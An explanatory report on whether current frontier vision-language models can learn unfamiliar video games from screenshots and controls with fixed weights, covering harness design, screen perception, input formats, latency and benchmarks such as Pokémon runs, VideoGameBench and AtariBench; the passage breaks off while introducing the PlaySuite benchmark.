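# Can current frontier models learn an unfamiliar video game from screenshots and input controls without weight updates?

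## What the question means and how a language model is made to play

Video games have long been used to test artificial intelligence, and researchers and hobbyists now use them to test general-purpose language models. A program sends the model a screenshot of the game, the model replies with a button to press, and the program presses it and takes the next screenshot. The model must be a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. One reason to use games is that a single game can test perception, memory and planning together. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) starts from this idea and tests 13 models on six well-known games.

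The question is narrower than whether frontier models can play video games at all, because it sets four conditions. The player must be a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models available at a given date. It must not already know the game. It must see only the screen and act only through the ordinary controls, as a human player does. Its weights must stay fixed while it plays. Few published experiments meet all four conditions. The best-known runs use Pokémon games, which the models' training data covers in great detail.

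### Learning with fixed weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. If they stay fixed, playing a game does not change the model, and a new session starts with the same model as the first. Anything the model learns while playing must therefore be stored outside its weights.

Some of what the model learns while playing can stay in the context window, the limited amount of text and images that a model can take into account at once. A model that walked into a wall three turns ago can try another way if those turns are still in the window. Screenshots fill the window quickly, so a long run also needs notes, which the model writes for itself and reads on later turns. JARVIS-1, a Minecraft agent that *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) cites, looks up records of its earlier play when it plans.

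A model can also store what it learns as code. For example, it can write a small program that finds a route across a room and run it whenever it is needed again. Tong and Zhang (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?*, go further and ask the model for a program that plays the whole game, so the game never has to pause while the model computes its next move. Even strong models struggled to do this on the paper's 16 games.

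*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) formalizes this idea. Here $F_\theta$ is the model, with weights $\theta$, and $H_n$ is everything around it at step $n$ (instructions, memory and tools). Only $H_n$ can change. In the paper's scheme, the system proposes a revised $H$ after an interaction and adopts it only if it helps with the current task and does not break what worked before. The player is then the pair of $F_\theta$ and $H_n$, which can improve even though the weights stay fixed. This is learning in a modest sense, since the skill is lost if the notes are deleted. It is also the only kind available to most experimenters. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that it needs no retraining and works on commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot change.

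Reinforcement learning on the game itself, by contrast, has the system play many times, receive a numerical reward for doing well, and adjust its weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) trains agents this way on Pokémon Red, with rewards designed to get them out of the player's house, into the tall grass and through the first battle. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition on Pokémon Emerald in which a team from Hamburg trained small networks on the game and reached the first badge in 1 hour 14 minutes, a little faster than the average human player. But the team wrote rewards for that particular game, fed its networks the player's coordinates, and found that attempts to transfer the training helped with little beyond basic navigation. So although the result shows that a machine can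 learn Pokémon Emerald, it isn't evidence about whether a general model can learn an unfamiliar game.

The ban on weight updates applies during play, so a model counts as having fixed weights here even if its developer trained it on other games before release. Some of its skill at learning games may come from that earlier training, though. *LMGAME-BENCH* reports that reinforcement learning on the puzzle games Sokoban and Tetris also improved play on other games.

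### What "unfamiliar" can mean

In the weakest sense, a game is unfamiliar if the model's training data included no guides to it or pictures of it, even if it plays like hundreds of other games. A new platform game has gaps to jump over and enemies to avoid, so a model trained on text about platform games starts with most of the rules.

A game can also have an unknown map or unknown content inside a known genre or series. In *The Brave Wanderer*, the blogger Qingze Hu used a fan-made Pokémon game from January 2026 in which the player works for the villains. Its menus and battles work much as they do in any Pokémon game, but there was essentially no walkthrough for the model to have memorised. "Unknown" is still a matter of degree, since the story begins in a building that also appears in the official game FireRed.

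An unfamiliar game, in the most demanding sense, is one whose rules are unknown, so the player must find out what the controls do and even what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to test this, and requires every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It checks this by comparing solution programs. Two games are probably too alike if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

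Official Pokémon games are not unfamiliar in any of these senses. Karten and colleagues argue in the PokéAgent paper that Pokémon still takes models outside what they trained on, because turning knowledge of the game into thousands of good decisions is a different task from recalling it. That is a reasonable argument for using Pokémon to test planning, but not for using it to test whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because a model that already knows where a road leads does not have to discover it from the screen.

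### One turn of play, step by step

A language model plays a video game through a harness, or scaffold, which is the software that supplies its inputs (such as screenshots), carries out its actions (such as button presses) and manages its memory. Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". Hu found no published code and built a small harness, about 800 lines of Python, to check the claim, then published it alongside the blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run*.

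A vision-only harness gives the model screenshots and its own notes, with no map, coordinates or other game data. Hu's is connected to an emulator, a program that imitates a handheld console on a computer. One turn, a full cycle of observation, decision and action, goes like this:

1. The harness waits until the picture stops changing and takes one screenshot. It doubles the size by copying pixels and draws nothing on top.
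2. It sends the model that image and one block of text, which holds the model's current notes and a fixed line: "This is the current screen. What do you do next?" A check in the code stops the run if this message ever contains anything else. The model also has its standing instructions and the recent turns in view.
3. The model writes briefly what it sees and what it intends, then calls one of two tools. `press_buttons` takes a short list of presses, ideally one to five, or an empty list to wait. `update_notes` replaces the entire notebook with a new text.
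4. The harness passes the presses to the emulator. If the reply contains no tool call, the harness discards it and asks again with the same screenshot.
5. The next screenshot shows what happened. If nothing changed, the model should suspect a wall or a menu it overlooked, and think again before repeating the move.

The harness keeps at most 20 turns of this history. When the history reaches that limit, the harness asks the model for a progress summary and replaces the 20 turns, including all their images, with that summary. This is usually called compaction. The notes are stored outside the history, so compaction doesn't change them. By turn 500, the model has only the information from turn 1 that passed through about 25 summaries or stayed in the notebook through every rewrite.

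Hu's instructions are about 350 words long. They contain no routes or battle advice, and they forbid the model to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon. They include lessons from earlier failures, such as a warning that notes are past guesses and may be wrong. Hu added this warning after a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notebook and relied on that line for more than 1,800 turns. Hu also tells the model, incorrectly, that the game advances only when the model acts. In fact, the emulator keeps running while the model thinks. This error probably does little harm in Pokémon, which mostly waits for the player, but it would do harm in an action game.

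Even in a harness this thin, the wording of the instructions affects the model's behavior. The original instructions told the model to keep notes on its location, objective, team and lessons. In *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, Hu concluded that this list was a memory system of Hu's own design and replaced it with a blank page of limited size. Another model, Kimi K3, wrote frequent short notes in one run before the change. In one run after it, the notes were less frequent and about three times as long.

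### How much help a harness gives

Most harnesses do more than Hu's. Their builders add help where a model is weak, and each addition does part of the work that a human player does alone.

| What the harness adds | How it works | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Game-state data | Reads position, money or inventory from the game's memory and passes them on as text | Read these off the screen |
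| Map or overlay | Marks walkable tiles, or prints coordinates on the picture | Tell floor from wall |
| Pathfinder | Computes the presses that lead to a chosen spot | Plan a route and follow it |
| Helper models | Hand battles, puzzles or checks on the notes to a second copy of the model with its own instructions | Switch between tasks and catch its own mistakes |
| Guide or list of objectives | Supplies goals that a person wrote in advance | Find out what to do next |

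A harness's label is a poor guide to how much help the model gets. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a "minimalist" harness with a hand-built expert one, but even the minimalist one includes a text map of the visible area, which the software derives from game data. They add the map because current models are weak at spatial reasoning. One entrant in the PokéAgent competition gave the model no hidden map data but did give it a guidebook with the next destination and the right first Pokémon to choose. Hu read through nine of the better-known open-source Pokémon harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots. That harness had no memory and stopped after 100 turns.

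Using an extensive harness is legitimate and can show why a model fails. If a model fails with screenshots but succeeds once a program describes the screen in text, the experimenter has learned that the obstacle was reading the screen. It is a mistake, however, to credit that success to the model alone. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* (Bradshaw, 2025) raised this concern early, arguing that a test with enough scaffolding is hardly a test of the model any more. Credit is harder to assign when the harness lets the model build its own helpers. Karten and colleagues call this a meta-harness, and it starts the model with tools for writing code and defining sub-agents. If the model writes a pathfinder during play, it has worked that out under fixed weights. The same can't be said of a pathfinder that an engineer installed beforehand, though the two may look the same on screen.

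### What to count

Completion, whether the player reached the end, is the easiest result to understand, but it doesn't show how much help the player had or how long it wandered. Hu suspects that moving at random would eventually complete an open-world game. Completion also doesn't show whether the harness changed during the run. According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Joel Zhang, the developer behind Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run through Pokémon Blue, kept modifying the harness as difficulties arose, and only the second run used a fixed one.

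Milestones give partial credit. The PokéAgent speedrun has 15 between the opening town and the first gym leader, but they may not be equally hard, and a player can learn a good deal between two of them without earning any credit. A puzzle game may have no clear milestones. In Sokoban, for example, the player may have to push a box back off its target to solve the level.

Counts of effort are less exact than they look because projects use different units. Suppose a player walks five tiles up a corridor with a single reply. Hu counts that as one turn, and the PokéAgent rules count it as one action. *Continual Harness* would record five button presses. ARC-AGI-3 counts every input that affects the game, but not reasoning or tool calls. Karten and colleagues found that the Pokémon projects of 2025 reported "steps", "actions" and "turns" without shared definitions, so a figure of 35,000 from one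 project cannot be compared directly with 6,470 from another.

Action efficiency at least provides a fixed standard, because it compares the number of game actions a player needs to finish a level with the number people need. The ARC Prize Foundation divides a strong human player's count by the model's count and squares the result, so a model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1% for that level. The measure doesn't count the computation a model uses to choose its actions. It also rewards prior knowledge of the game, so it is meaningful only for games that are new to the player.

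Clock time depends on whether the game is paused while the model generates its response. Many livestreamed runs pause it, but the PokéAgent speedrun does not. In that speedrun, an average person needs 1 hour 22 minutes to reach the first badge, and the top human speedrunner needs 18 minutes. Money is the most practical measure but the least stable. Two runs of 2,000 turns with Hu's harness and the same model cost $73.50 and $113.44, and Hu reports that a one-line mistake in how the program reuses earlier text can cost 24% of a run.

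Results also vary widely by chance. With the same harness on the same route, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took anywhere from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes. Bradshaw thought a rigorous comparison would need at least ten full playthroughs, which in 2025 meant perhaps a year of running time. Many public results rest on a single run. None of these figures measures learning by itself. To measure learning, an experimenter has to compare the player with itself, for example on a first and second attempt at the same game, or with and without its notes.

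## Reading the screen

With a vision-only harness, the model gets all new information about the game from screenshots, so misreading one also leads to mistakes in the steps that follow. For example, the model may plan a route through a wall.

### How a screenshot becomes tokens

Language models process tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. For an image, the system cuts the picture into small squares called patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, which the model takes in alongside the text. In Claude models a patch measures 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers. An image of width $w$ and height $h$ therefore costs

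$$\left\lceil \frac{w}{28} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{h}{28} \right\rceil$$

tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for its recent models.

An old game's screen therefore yields very few tokens. The screen of Pokémon Red measures 160 by 144 pixels, according to *Orak* (2025), a benchmark that includes the game. Claude receives it as 36 tokens. The screen shows 90 squares of the game world, each 16 pixels wide, so one token covers the area of about three squares. If the harness doubles the picture's width and height, Claude gets 132 tokens, but every square falls across four patches. OpenAI's patches fit the doubled screen exactly, one to a square.

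Enlarging a screenshot helps the model read it by giving it more tokens for the same detail, though it adds no information. Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *See, Symbolize, Act*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to list the objects in frames from three Atari games, with their positions. They scored the lists with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes missed and invented objects. The average score was 0.31 at the original 160 by 210 pixels and 0.68 at 1280 by 720. Anthropic warns in its guide that Claude may make mistakes on images under 200 pixels, and an unenlarged Game Boy screen is well under that.

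Very large screenshots can lose detail because the system shrinks them to fit a limit. Google lets developers set this limit for some models. Google's *Vision understanding* gives a range of 70 to 1,120 tokens per image, with lower settings running faster but preserving less detail. Shrinking also affects coordinates. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that Claude gives positions in the shrunken image. Older Claude models reduce a 1920 by 1080 screenshot to 1456 by 819, so the middle of the screen is at about (728, 410) for the model and (960, 540) for the game. If the harness doesn't convert the coordinates, a click meant for the middle lands more than 200 pixels too far left. An observer could mistake this harness bug for poor vision in the model.

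Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 accepts images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models. This should help with a crowded desktop game, but it probably doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 was better at Pokémon Red. The Game Boy screen takes only 1,440 tokens even when enlarged to seven times its original width and height, which is within the earlier models' limit of 1,568. Changes in training are a more likely cause.

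### Text, objects, positions and walls

A player needs at least four kinds of information from a screenshot: what the text says, what the objects are, where they are on the grid, and which squares it can walk on.

Text seems to be the easiest part of the screen for models to read, although the evidence is indirect. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games, with only the raw screen as input. The models did relatively well on tasks in static menus, which consist largely of text, and badly on tasks that required walking up to an object or character and interacting with it. Models can also read text correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. In Pokémon Red, Opus 4.7 was looking for the Pokémon Center and passed it. The sign said "Poké", but the model decided the building was the shop because its roof was blue, as shop roofs are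 in later Pokémon games.

A model can be good at naming objects on the screen without being able to locate them precisely. *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability* (Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein, 2026) tested five models on *The Incredible Machine 2*, a puzzle game about building chain reactions with a mouse, and none solved a complete puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini were the best at naming objects, but the boxes they drew around objects were usually nearby and overlapped them poorly. Both models also rounded their coordinates to the nearest ten. The paper calls them "Blind Strategists" because they made sensible plans but missed their targets.

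Those two models date from 2025. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and measured the skills separately. It gave each model every board twice, once as a picture and once as a grid of text symbols. Both versions contain the same information, so the difference in score, which the paper calls the visual cost, is what the model loses by having to read pixels. The table gives the picture score first and the text score second, in per cent. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is a small open model.

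| Task | GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a marked square | 94.3 / 98.3 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 44.2 / 75.8 |
| Give the row and column of a marked square | 89.7 / 99.2 | 97.0 / 100.0 | 23.3 / 83.3 |
| The same, with row and column numbers printed along the edge (picture only) | 97.9 | 99.9 | 75.4 |
| Predict the result of one move | 99.4 / 98.2 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 81.0 |
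| Solve the level, with a new view of the board after at most three moves | 81.3 / 85.3 | 87.1 / 84.0 | 5.8 / 32.4 |

The two large commercial models can read a clean Sokoban board, but they locate squares less reliably than the table suggests. When the team drew mazes in flat colours without grid lines, GPT-6.1 gave the right row and column only 43.3% of the time. Adding numbers along the edge brought its accuracy back to 88.8%. The difficulty appears to be counting rows and columns of similar-looking squares. The smaller models' mistakes fit this explanation. Three quarters of Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's wrong answers were off by a single square, and the 8B Thinking model's accuracy fell from 40.4% on boards six squares wide to 8.8% on boards twelve squares wide. OpenAI's guide also lists chess positions as something its models struggle to identify.

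The one-move test also covers the fourth skill, judging where the player can walk, because many of the moves run into a wall or a box that won't budge. GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash made almost no mistakes there, on boards of six or eight squares a side. But Sokoban's rules are simple and well known, and its walls are easy to recognize. In an unfamiliar game, the screenshot may not show where the player can walk. A dark rectangle could be a doorway or a rug, and the player has to walk into it to find out.

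Real game screens are also messier than generated boards. The best model in *GameBoyWorlds*, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks. Ashok and colleagues found that it often misjudged exactly where things were on the screen and failed to line its character up with them. They used an AI system to sort the failures and checked only some of its labels by hand. They also tested only the smaller and cheaper commercial models, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. An earlier benchmark, *VS-Bench* (2025), judged models' perception adequate for a set of multi-agent games. These judgments of perception depend heavily on which screens the researchers chose.

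A model that writes code to read the screen can have similar trouble. Tong and Zhang found that models writing such code often guessed which colours to look for. A program might search for a range of yellow that the game never uses and find nothing on a screen full of bright, distinct objects. Even when the code worked, positions were off by a pixel or two, and those errors added up over later calculations.

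Two experiments that changed the weights help locate the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained only the vision part of the small Qwen model on reading boards. Its accuracy at locating squares rose from 23.3% to 90.8%, and its success on mazes it had never trained on rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, trained another small model to copy whole Pac-Man maps from screenshots, and it copied 80.4% of them without a single wrong square. A model with fixed weights can't improve its vision this way during play, but the results show that the pixels contain the information and that the vision component fails to pass it on without this training.

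### What Claude saw in Pokémon Red

The longest record of perception errors comes from Pokémon Red. It consists of errors people noticed while watching models play, so it has few controlled comparisons, but it covers several generations of models on the same screens. The models played versions of the game that add colour to the original.

*Research Notes*, an anonymous 2025 write-up, judges that Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, playing with nearly the same harness, could all barely see the game. The first room has a staircase in the back-right corner. The models usually walked to the bed or a plant, confident that the stairs were there, and then wandered for 50 to 70 actions or more until they found the staircase by accident. They also mistook items on the ground for people and imagined buildings on empty ground. Gemini did somewhat better than Claude. o3 once went straight to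 the stairs, but another time it treated the bed as a staircase for hundreds of actions. The models made these mistakes even though the harness coloured blocked squares red, walkable squares cyan and characters maroon.

Claude Opus 4.5, which took over the ClaudePlaysPokemon livestream in late 2025, was much better at reading the screen, though three kinds of object still slowed it down. Regular viewers reported that it found doors without trouble and recognised gyms and shops as soon as they appeared.

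The player has to cut down a tree to reach one gym. Opus 4.5 circled the gym for about 8,000 turns. It walked past the tree while looking for an open path, then noticed it a few minutes later on the way back. It eventually left to do something else, and when it returned more than 13,000 turns later, it found the right tree almost immediately.

Opus 4.5 also had trouble finding the card key in Silph Co., an office building with many floors. The key lies on the ground, and the model had come to treat items on the ground as worthless and often failed to notice them. It rarely noticed the key, and when it did, it tended to dismiss it as an irrelevant character. Getting through the building took just over 50,000 turns, compared with 29,000 for everything before it.

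The last was the floor switch in Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game where the player pushes boulders onto switches. Viewers reported that Opus 4.5 could not see the switches and had to push boulders blindly. Opus 4.6 got stuck there for months. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach, but the later puzzles had too many squares for this method. Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and it finished the game in May 2026. It still made odd mistakes. It could see the trees that can be cut but did not always realise that it could cut them, and it mistook a door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt, so it could not work out how to use the card key there.

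### Failing to see or failing to reason

Accounts differ on whether Opus 4.6 could see the switches. According to one account of the run, it couldn't, and better vision let Opus 4.7 finish. One viewer objected that Opus 4.6 did see the switch. The viewer said the model noticed a tile that looked different from the others and wondered what it was, but usually dismissed it as an item or "floor decoration". Sometimes it suggested that the tile might be a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. It once wrote a note on what a switch looks like, which helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its memory. The viewer argued that a child who needs somewhere to push a boulder would try the one odd-looking tile first.

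If those reports are accurate, Opus 4.6 received some information about any tile it described, so it was not simply blind. The tree suggests the same. Opus 4.5 missed it, then spotted it within minutes, with the same weights and much the same picture, after what it was looking for had changed. Viewers also saw the reverse error when Opus 4.5, after searching for an elevator for hours, "found" it in a plain grey wall.

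But the model's vision may still have been part of the problem. It may have detected the switch only faintly or only on some turns, which would have made the switch easy to dismiss. Opus 4.7's success doesn't settle whether vision was the cause, because its harness had also changed and it was quicker to try something else when stuck. A better test would be to show Opus 4.6 single frames outside the game and ask which floor tiles differ from the rest. If it reliably picked out the switch, the problem would be how it used the information.

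The Sokoban experiment was cleaner because it changed only whether the models received the board as a picture or as text. When GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could check the board every few moves, they did about as well from pictures as from text. They failed mostly because of poor planning. Of 140 failed attempts, 131 ended with a push that made the level impossible to finish. The small Qwen model's main obstacle was reading the picture.

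The same experiment shows why success rates are a poor guide to vision. When the small Qwen model had to plan a whole Sokoban level in one reply, switching from text to images lowered its success rate by only 7.6 points, because it nearly always failed even from text. In mazes, where planning is easier and mistakes are reversible, the switch lowered its success rate by 37.7 points. The model read images equally badly in both games, but its poor planning hid this in Sokoban. Likewise, when a model gets stuck on a hard boulder puzzle in Pokémon, we may learn very little about how well it sees.

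### Visual aids and what they do

Harness builders have tried several ways to make the screen easier to read.

**Coordinates on the image.** *Research Notes* printed grid coordinates on each screenshot because Claude 3.7 could not tell which tile was which, and so picked the wrong destinations when using a tool that walks to a chosen square. In the Sokoban study, numbers along the edge raised the small Qwen model's success rate from 13.8% to 38.7% in mazes, and from 5.8% to 18.7% in Sokoban with repeated views of the board. Plain grid lines helped far less, which makes sense if the model struggles to count.

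**Colours and labels.** Colouring the walkable squares made the 2025 models try to walk through walls less often, but did not stop them entirely. The same author also let models attach permanent labels to places on the map. This kept Claude from forgetting where the Pokémon Center was, though a wrong label could mislead it for hundreds of actions. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's harness used the game's memory to label tiles by type, including "cuttable" and "spinner". *Research Notes* speculates that Gemini may have got further than Claude only because it could recognise the tree that has to be cut, but with such labels Gemini would not have needed to recognise it.

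Baghel and Chopra gave three models a list of exact object positions, read from the game's memory, along with each screenshot. All three models then scored higher in all three Atari games. Claude Sonnet 4's Pong score rose from −16 to −1. When the models had to make the list themselves, the benefit depended on how accurately they identified the objects. Claude, the most accurate of the three, still improved to −3 in Pong. GPT-4o made a poor list, and its Space Invaders score fell from 130 to 65. The models also did badly when given exact positions without the screenshot, with Claude scoring zero in Breakout. Each result is an average of only two runs, so small differences mean little.

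**Zooming and saved screenshots.** For Opus 4.7, the developer of ClaudePlaysPokemon added a tool that enlarges part of the screen and another that saves screenshots for later. Zooming let the model tell which way the arrows pointed on the floor of Team Rocket's hideout, but it did not need the tool to see the Victory Road switches. Saved screenshots also helped. When Opus 4.7 later came across the real shop, it checked its screenshot and concluded that the blue-roofed "Poké" building had probably been the Pokémon Center. Viewers didn't think either tool decided the run. Nobody has reported a full run of an older model with the same tools, so judgments of their effect rest on impressions.

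The need for such aids has fallen quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed an overlay to make sense of the pixel art, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*, but Fable 5 needed none in Anthropic's FireRed run. The comparison is inexact because FireRed is a 2004 remake with a larger screen and more detailed graphics than the original, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played.

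## Pressing keys, moving the mouse and keeping up with the game

The way a harness converts a model's replies into key presses or mouse movements limits how well the model can play. If the harness offers only short taps, the model can't hold down an accelerator. If the game keeps running while the model takes several seconds to reply, its key press comes too late, even if it read the screen correctly.

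### Turning a reply into input

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) uses a wide range of controls because it mixes Game Boy games, which use a few buttons, with MS-DOS games, which use a keyboard and mouse. In the MS-DOS games, each reply contains the model's reasoning, an action and the details of that action. If the action is `press_key` and the detail is `ArrowLeft`, for example, the harness presses the left arrow key for a tenth of a second. The table shows the main formats in use.

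| Format | Example | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Named button | Press A | What the button does |
| Timed press | Hold the up arrow for two seconds | How far the character moves in that time |
| Mouse position | Move to (125, 125), then click | Where the target is on the screen |
| Relative mouse movement | Move the mouse left to turn the view | How far the view turns |
| Queued sequence | Up, up, A, with no new screenshot in between | What will happen after each press |
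| Program | Code that reads every frame and presses the keys itself | How to respond to anything that may come up |

Directional buttons and a mouse require different skills. A model has to give a door's position on the screen to click on it, but has to know where the door is relative to the character to walk there with directional buttons. In the Game Boy game *Link's Awakening*, all the models that Zhang and colleagues tested identified the exit at the bottom of the screen, but pressed "down" repeatedly regardless of where the character was standing.

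VideoGameBench also includes three simple practice games that test the controls separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro both clicked on all ten targets, but when the task was to drag a marker along a path, Claude completed only one of ten levels and the other four models completed none. Claude also solved eight of ten mazes with the arrow keys, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five. One of the researchers finished all three games using the same interface and command format, so the interface wasn't the obstacle. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

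### How many presses to send at once

Sending several key presses in one reply saves time and money because the harness calls the model less often. But the model gets no new screenshot until the sequence ends. If another character steps in the way after the second press, the harness still makes the remaining presses, which may start a conversation and choose answers that the model never read.

If each press has a 5% chance of turning out differently from what the model expected, a sequence of two presses goes as planned about 90% of the time, but a sequence of ten only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The risk per press is close to zero in a menu, so long sequences are fairly safe there, but it is much higher among moving enemies. In their instructions for the racing game *The Need for Speed*, Zhang and colleagues suggest holding the accelerator with `hold_key ArrowUp 5000`,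 but warn the model not to choose too high a number because it also has to react and turn.

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with two models in four Atari games, where each action lasts a tenth of a second. It tested limits of one, five and ten actions per reply. The limit made no significant difference in seven of the eight pairings of model and game. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash in Breakout, a game about bouncing a ball off a paddle. It averaged 4.6 points with a limit of one action and 3.7 with a limit of ten.

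This doesn't show that long sequences are harmless, because the models could send short ones. In the main AtariBench test, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 27,938 replies over 200 runs of 300 actions each, an average of about two actions per reply when it could have sent ten.

### What a delay does to play

If a game shows $f$ frames a second and the model takes $L$ seconds to reply, the game moves on by

$$N = f \times L$$

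frames before the harness can press anything. At 60 frames a second, a five-second reply costs 300 frames. An enemy that walks one pixel per frame covers 300 pixels in that time, nearly twice the width of a Game Boy screen. If the model saw the enemy approaching and chose to jump, the enemy has already hit the character or gone past by the time the character jumps. A person who reacts in a quarter of a second loses only 15 frames.

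A somewhat faster model would still be too slow for many games. Fu and colleagues show an enemy shot in the Atari game Assault that hits the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears. A model that replies in one second takes about five times that long.

The delay also leaves the character standing still. If a reply contains half a second of presses and takes five seconds to produce, the character acts for about 9% of the time. The model can fill the gap by sending five seconds of presses, but then the last press is based on a screenshot ten seconds old. Zhang and colleagues found that giving the model more past screenshots and notes made its replies even slower. So in a game that doesn't pause between replies, giving the model more to learn from also delays its reactions.

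None of this matters much in games that wait for the player, such as Pokémon or the strategy game *Civilization*. For other games, a harness can pause the game while the model is thinking. The benchmarks below differ mainly in whether they pause the game.

### The 2025 attempt at real-time play

VideoGameBench, published in May 2025, is now mainly of historical interest, but it was designed to test almost exactly the conditions in this report's question. The model receives raw screenshots and a description of the game's goal and controls. The rules forbid overlays, maps and data from the game's memory. The ten test games include the shooter *Doom II*, the platform game *Kirby's Dream Land* and *Pokémon Crystal*. Most of the public ones keep running while the model generates its response.

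Three of the ten games are secret and run on a private server, so developers can't tune an agent to them. The model may still be familiar with these games from guides in its training data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guides and video walkthroughs exist for practically every game.

The team measured progress by automatically comparing the frames of each run with images of checkpoints from YouTube walkthroughs. A run's score is how far through the walkthrough the last checkpoint it reached appears. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 0.48% across the ten games. It reached the first checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land*, 4.8% of the way through that game, and no checkpoint in the other nine. GPT-4o averaged 0.09%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored zero.

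The team also made a paused version, VideoGameBench Lite, with three of the public test games. The best score there was 1.6%, about three times higher, but only because the average covers three games instead of ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the same checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land* as before. Pausing did help GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached that checkpoint only in the paused version. Zhang and colleagues also report that the models played visibly better with pauses, even in *Doom II*, where none of them reached a checkpoint. Removing the delay therefore helped, but models of that time still made little progress.

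The results have other weaknesses. Each model had one run per game, and the team stopped runs early if the model made too little progress. The instructions for the MS-DOS games also contained a leftover mention of an on-screen coordinate grid that wasn't there, which may have hurt the models in games that use a mouse. Every model scored zero on the secret games and on nearly all the famous ones, so the scores can't show whether secrecy made a difference.

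### Fast games with the clock stopped

AtariBench, from November 2026, tests what difficulties remain when the harness removes the delay by pausing the game during every reply. It uses 20 games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. Each combination of model and settings plays every game ten times, for 30 seconds of game time per run. The model receives the rules, the meaning of each button, the current frame, and recordings of its last three turns and of the last three in which it scored points or lost a life. Because the instructions explain how to play, the benchmark tests control much more than discovery.

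Fu and colleagues tested nine models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, and a player that pressed buttons at random stayed near the bottom. They did not test the strongest models available by November, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4.

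The paper also compares these models with small agents, each trained by reinforcement learning on a single Atari game. Such agents were publicly available for 16 of the 20 games and ranked first on 14 of those. They aren't evidence about learning with fixed weights, but they show that much higher scores were possible under the same time limit and that slow replies can't explain the general models' low scores.

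Motion seems to be a large part of the difficulty. The team asked several models 60 multiple-choice questions about short sequences of frames. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered every question about what was visible in a single frame, but at most 69% of the questions about which way something was moving. GPT-5.4 did best on motion among the models tested as players, with 74%. In one Breakout run, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that the ball was falling to the right when it was falling to the left, and then sent five moves to the right. This kind of error is more harmful when moves are queued, because the model can't check the ball's position until the sequence is over.

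To find the most common errors during play, Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, examine 300 turns by three of the players. It found a mistake in 106 of them. Of these mistakes, 41 were about motion or where something was heading, 27 were in choosing or carrying out an action, and only one was a misunderstanding of the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol may have misjudged some turns, but it answered 93% of the motion questions correctly when the team checked it. That score also suggests that newer models judge motion much better than the ones in the ranking, although the team didn't have GPT-5.6 Sol play the games.

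More reasoning didn't reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the motion questions fell from 69% to 60% at a higher reasoning setting. More history could also cause errors. In the road-crossing game Freeway, GPT-5.4 described a car as being to the right of the player's chicken when it had already crossed to the left, as if an earlier frame were the current one. The team took 28 turns with position errors and asked the models again. The models made such an error in 11 cases with the full history and in 3 with only the current frame. A model with fixed weights needs its history to learn, but it also has to distinguish earlier frames from the current one.

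### Thousands of little-known games

PlaySuite, from October 2026, comes closer to testing unfamiliar games. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence*, Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2026) collected 5,734 small games from itch.io and from PyWeek, a game-writing competition. Models are less likely to have memorised walkthroughs for these than for commercial games, though their training data may still include some of the games or their source code.

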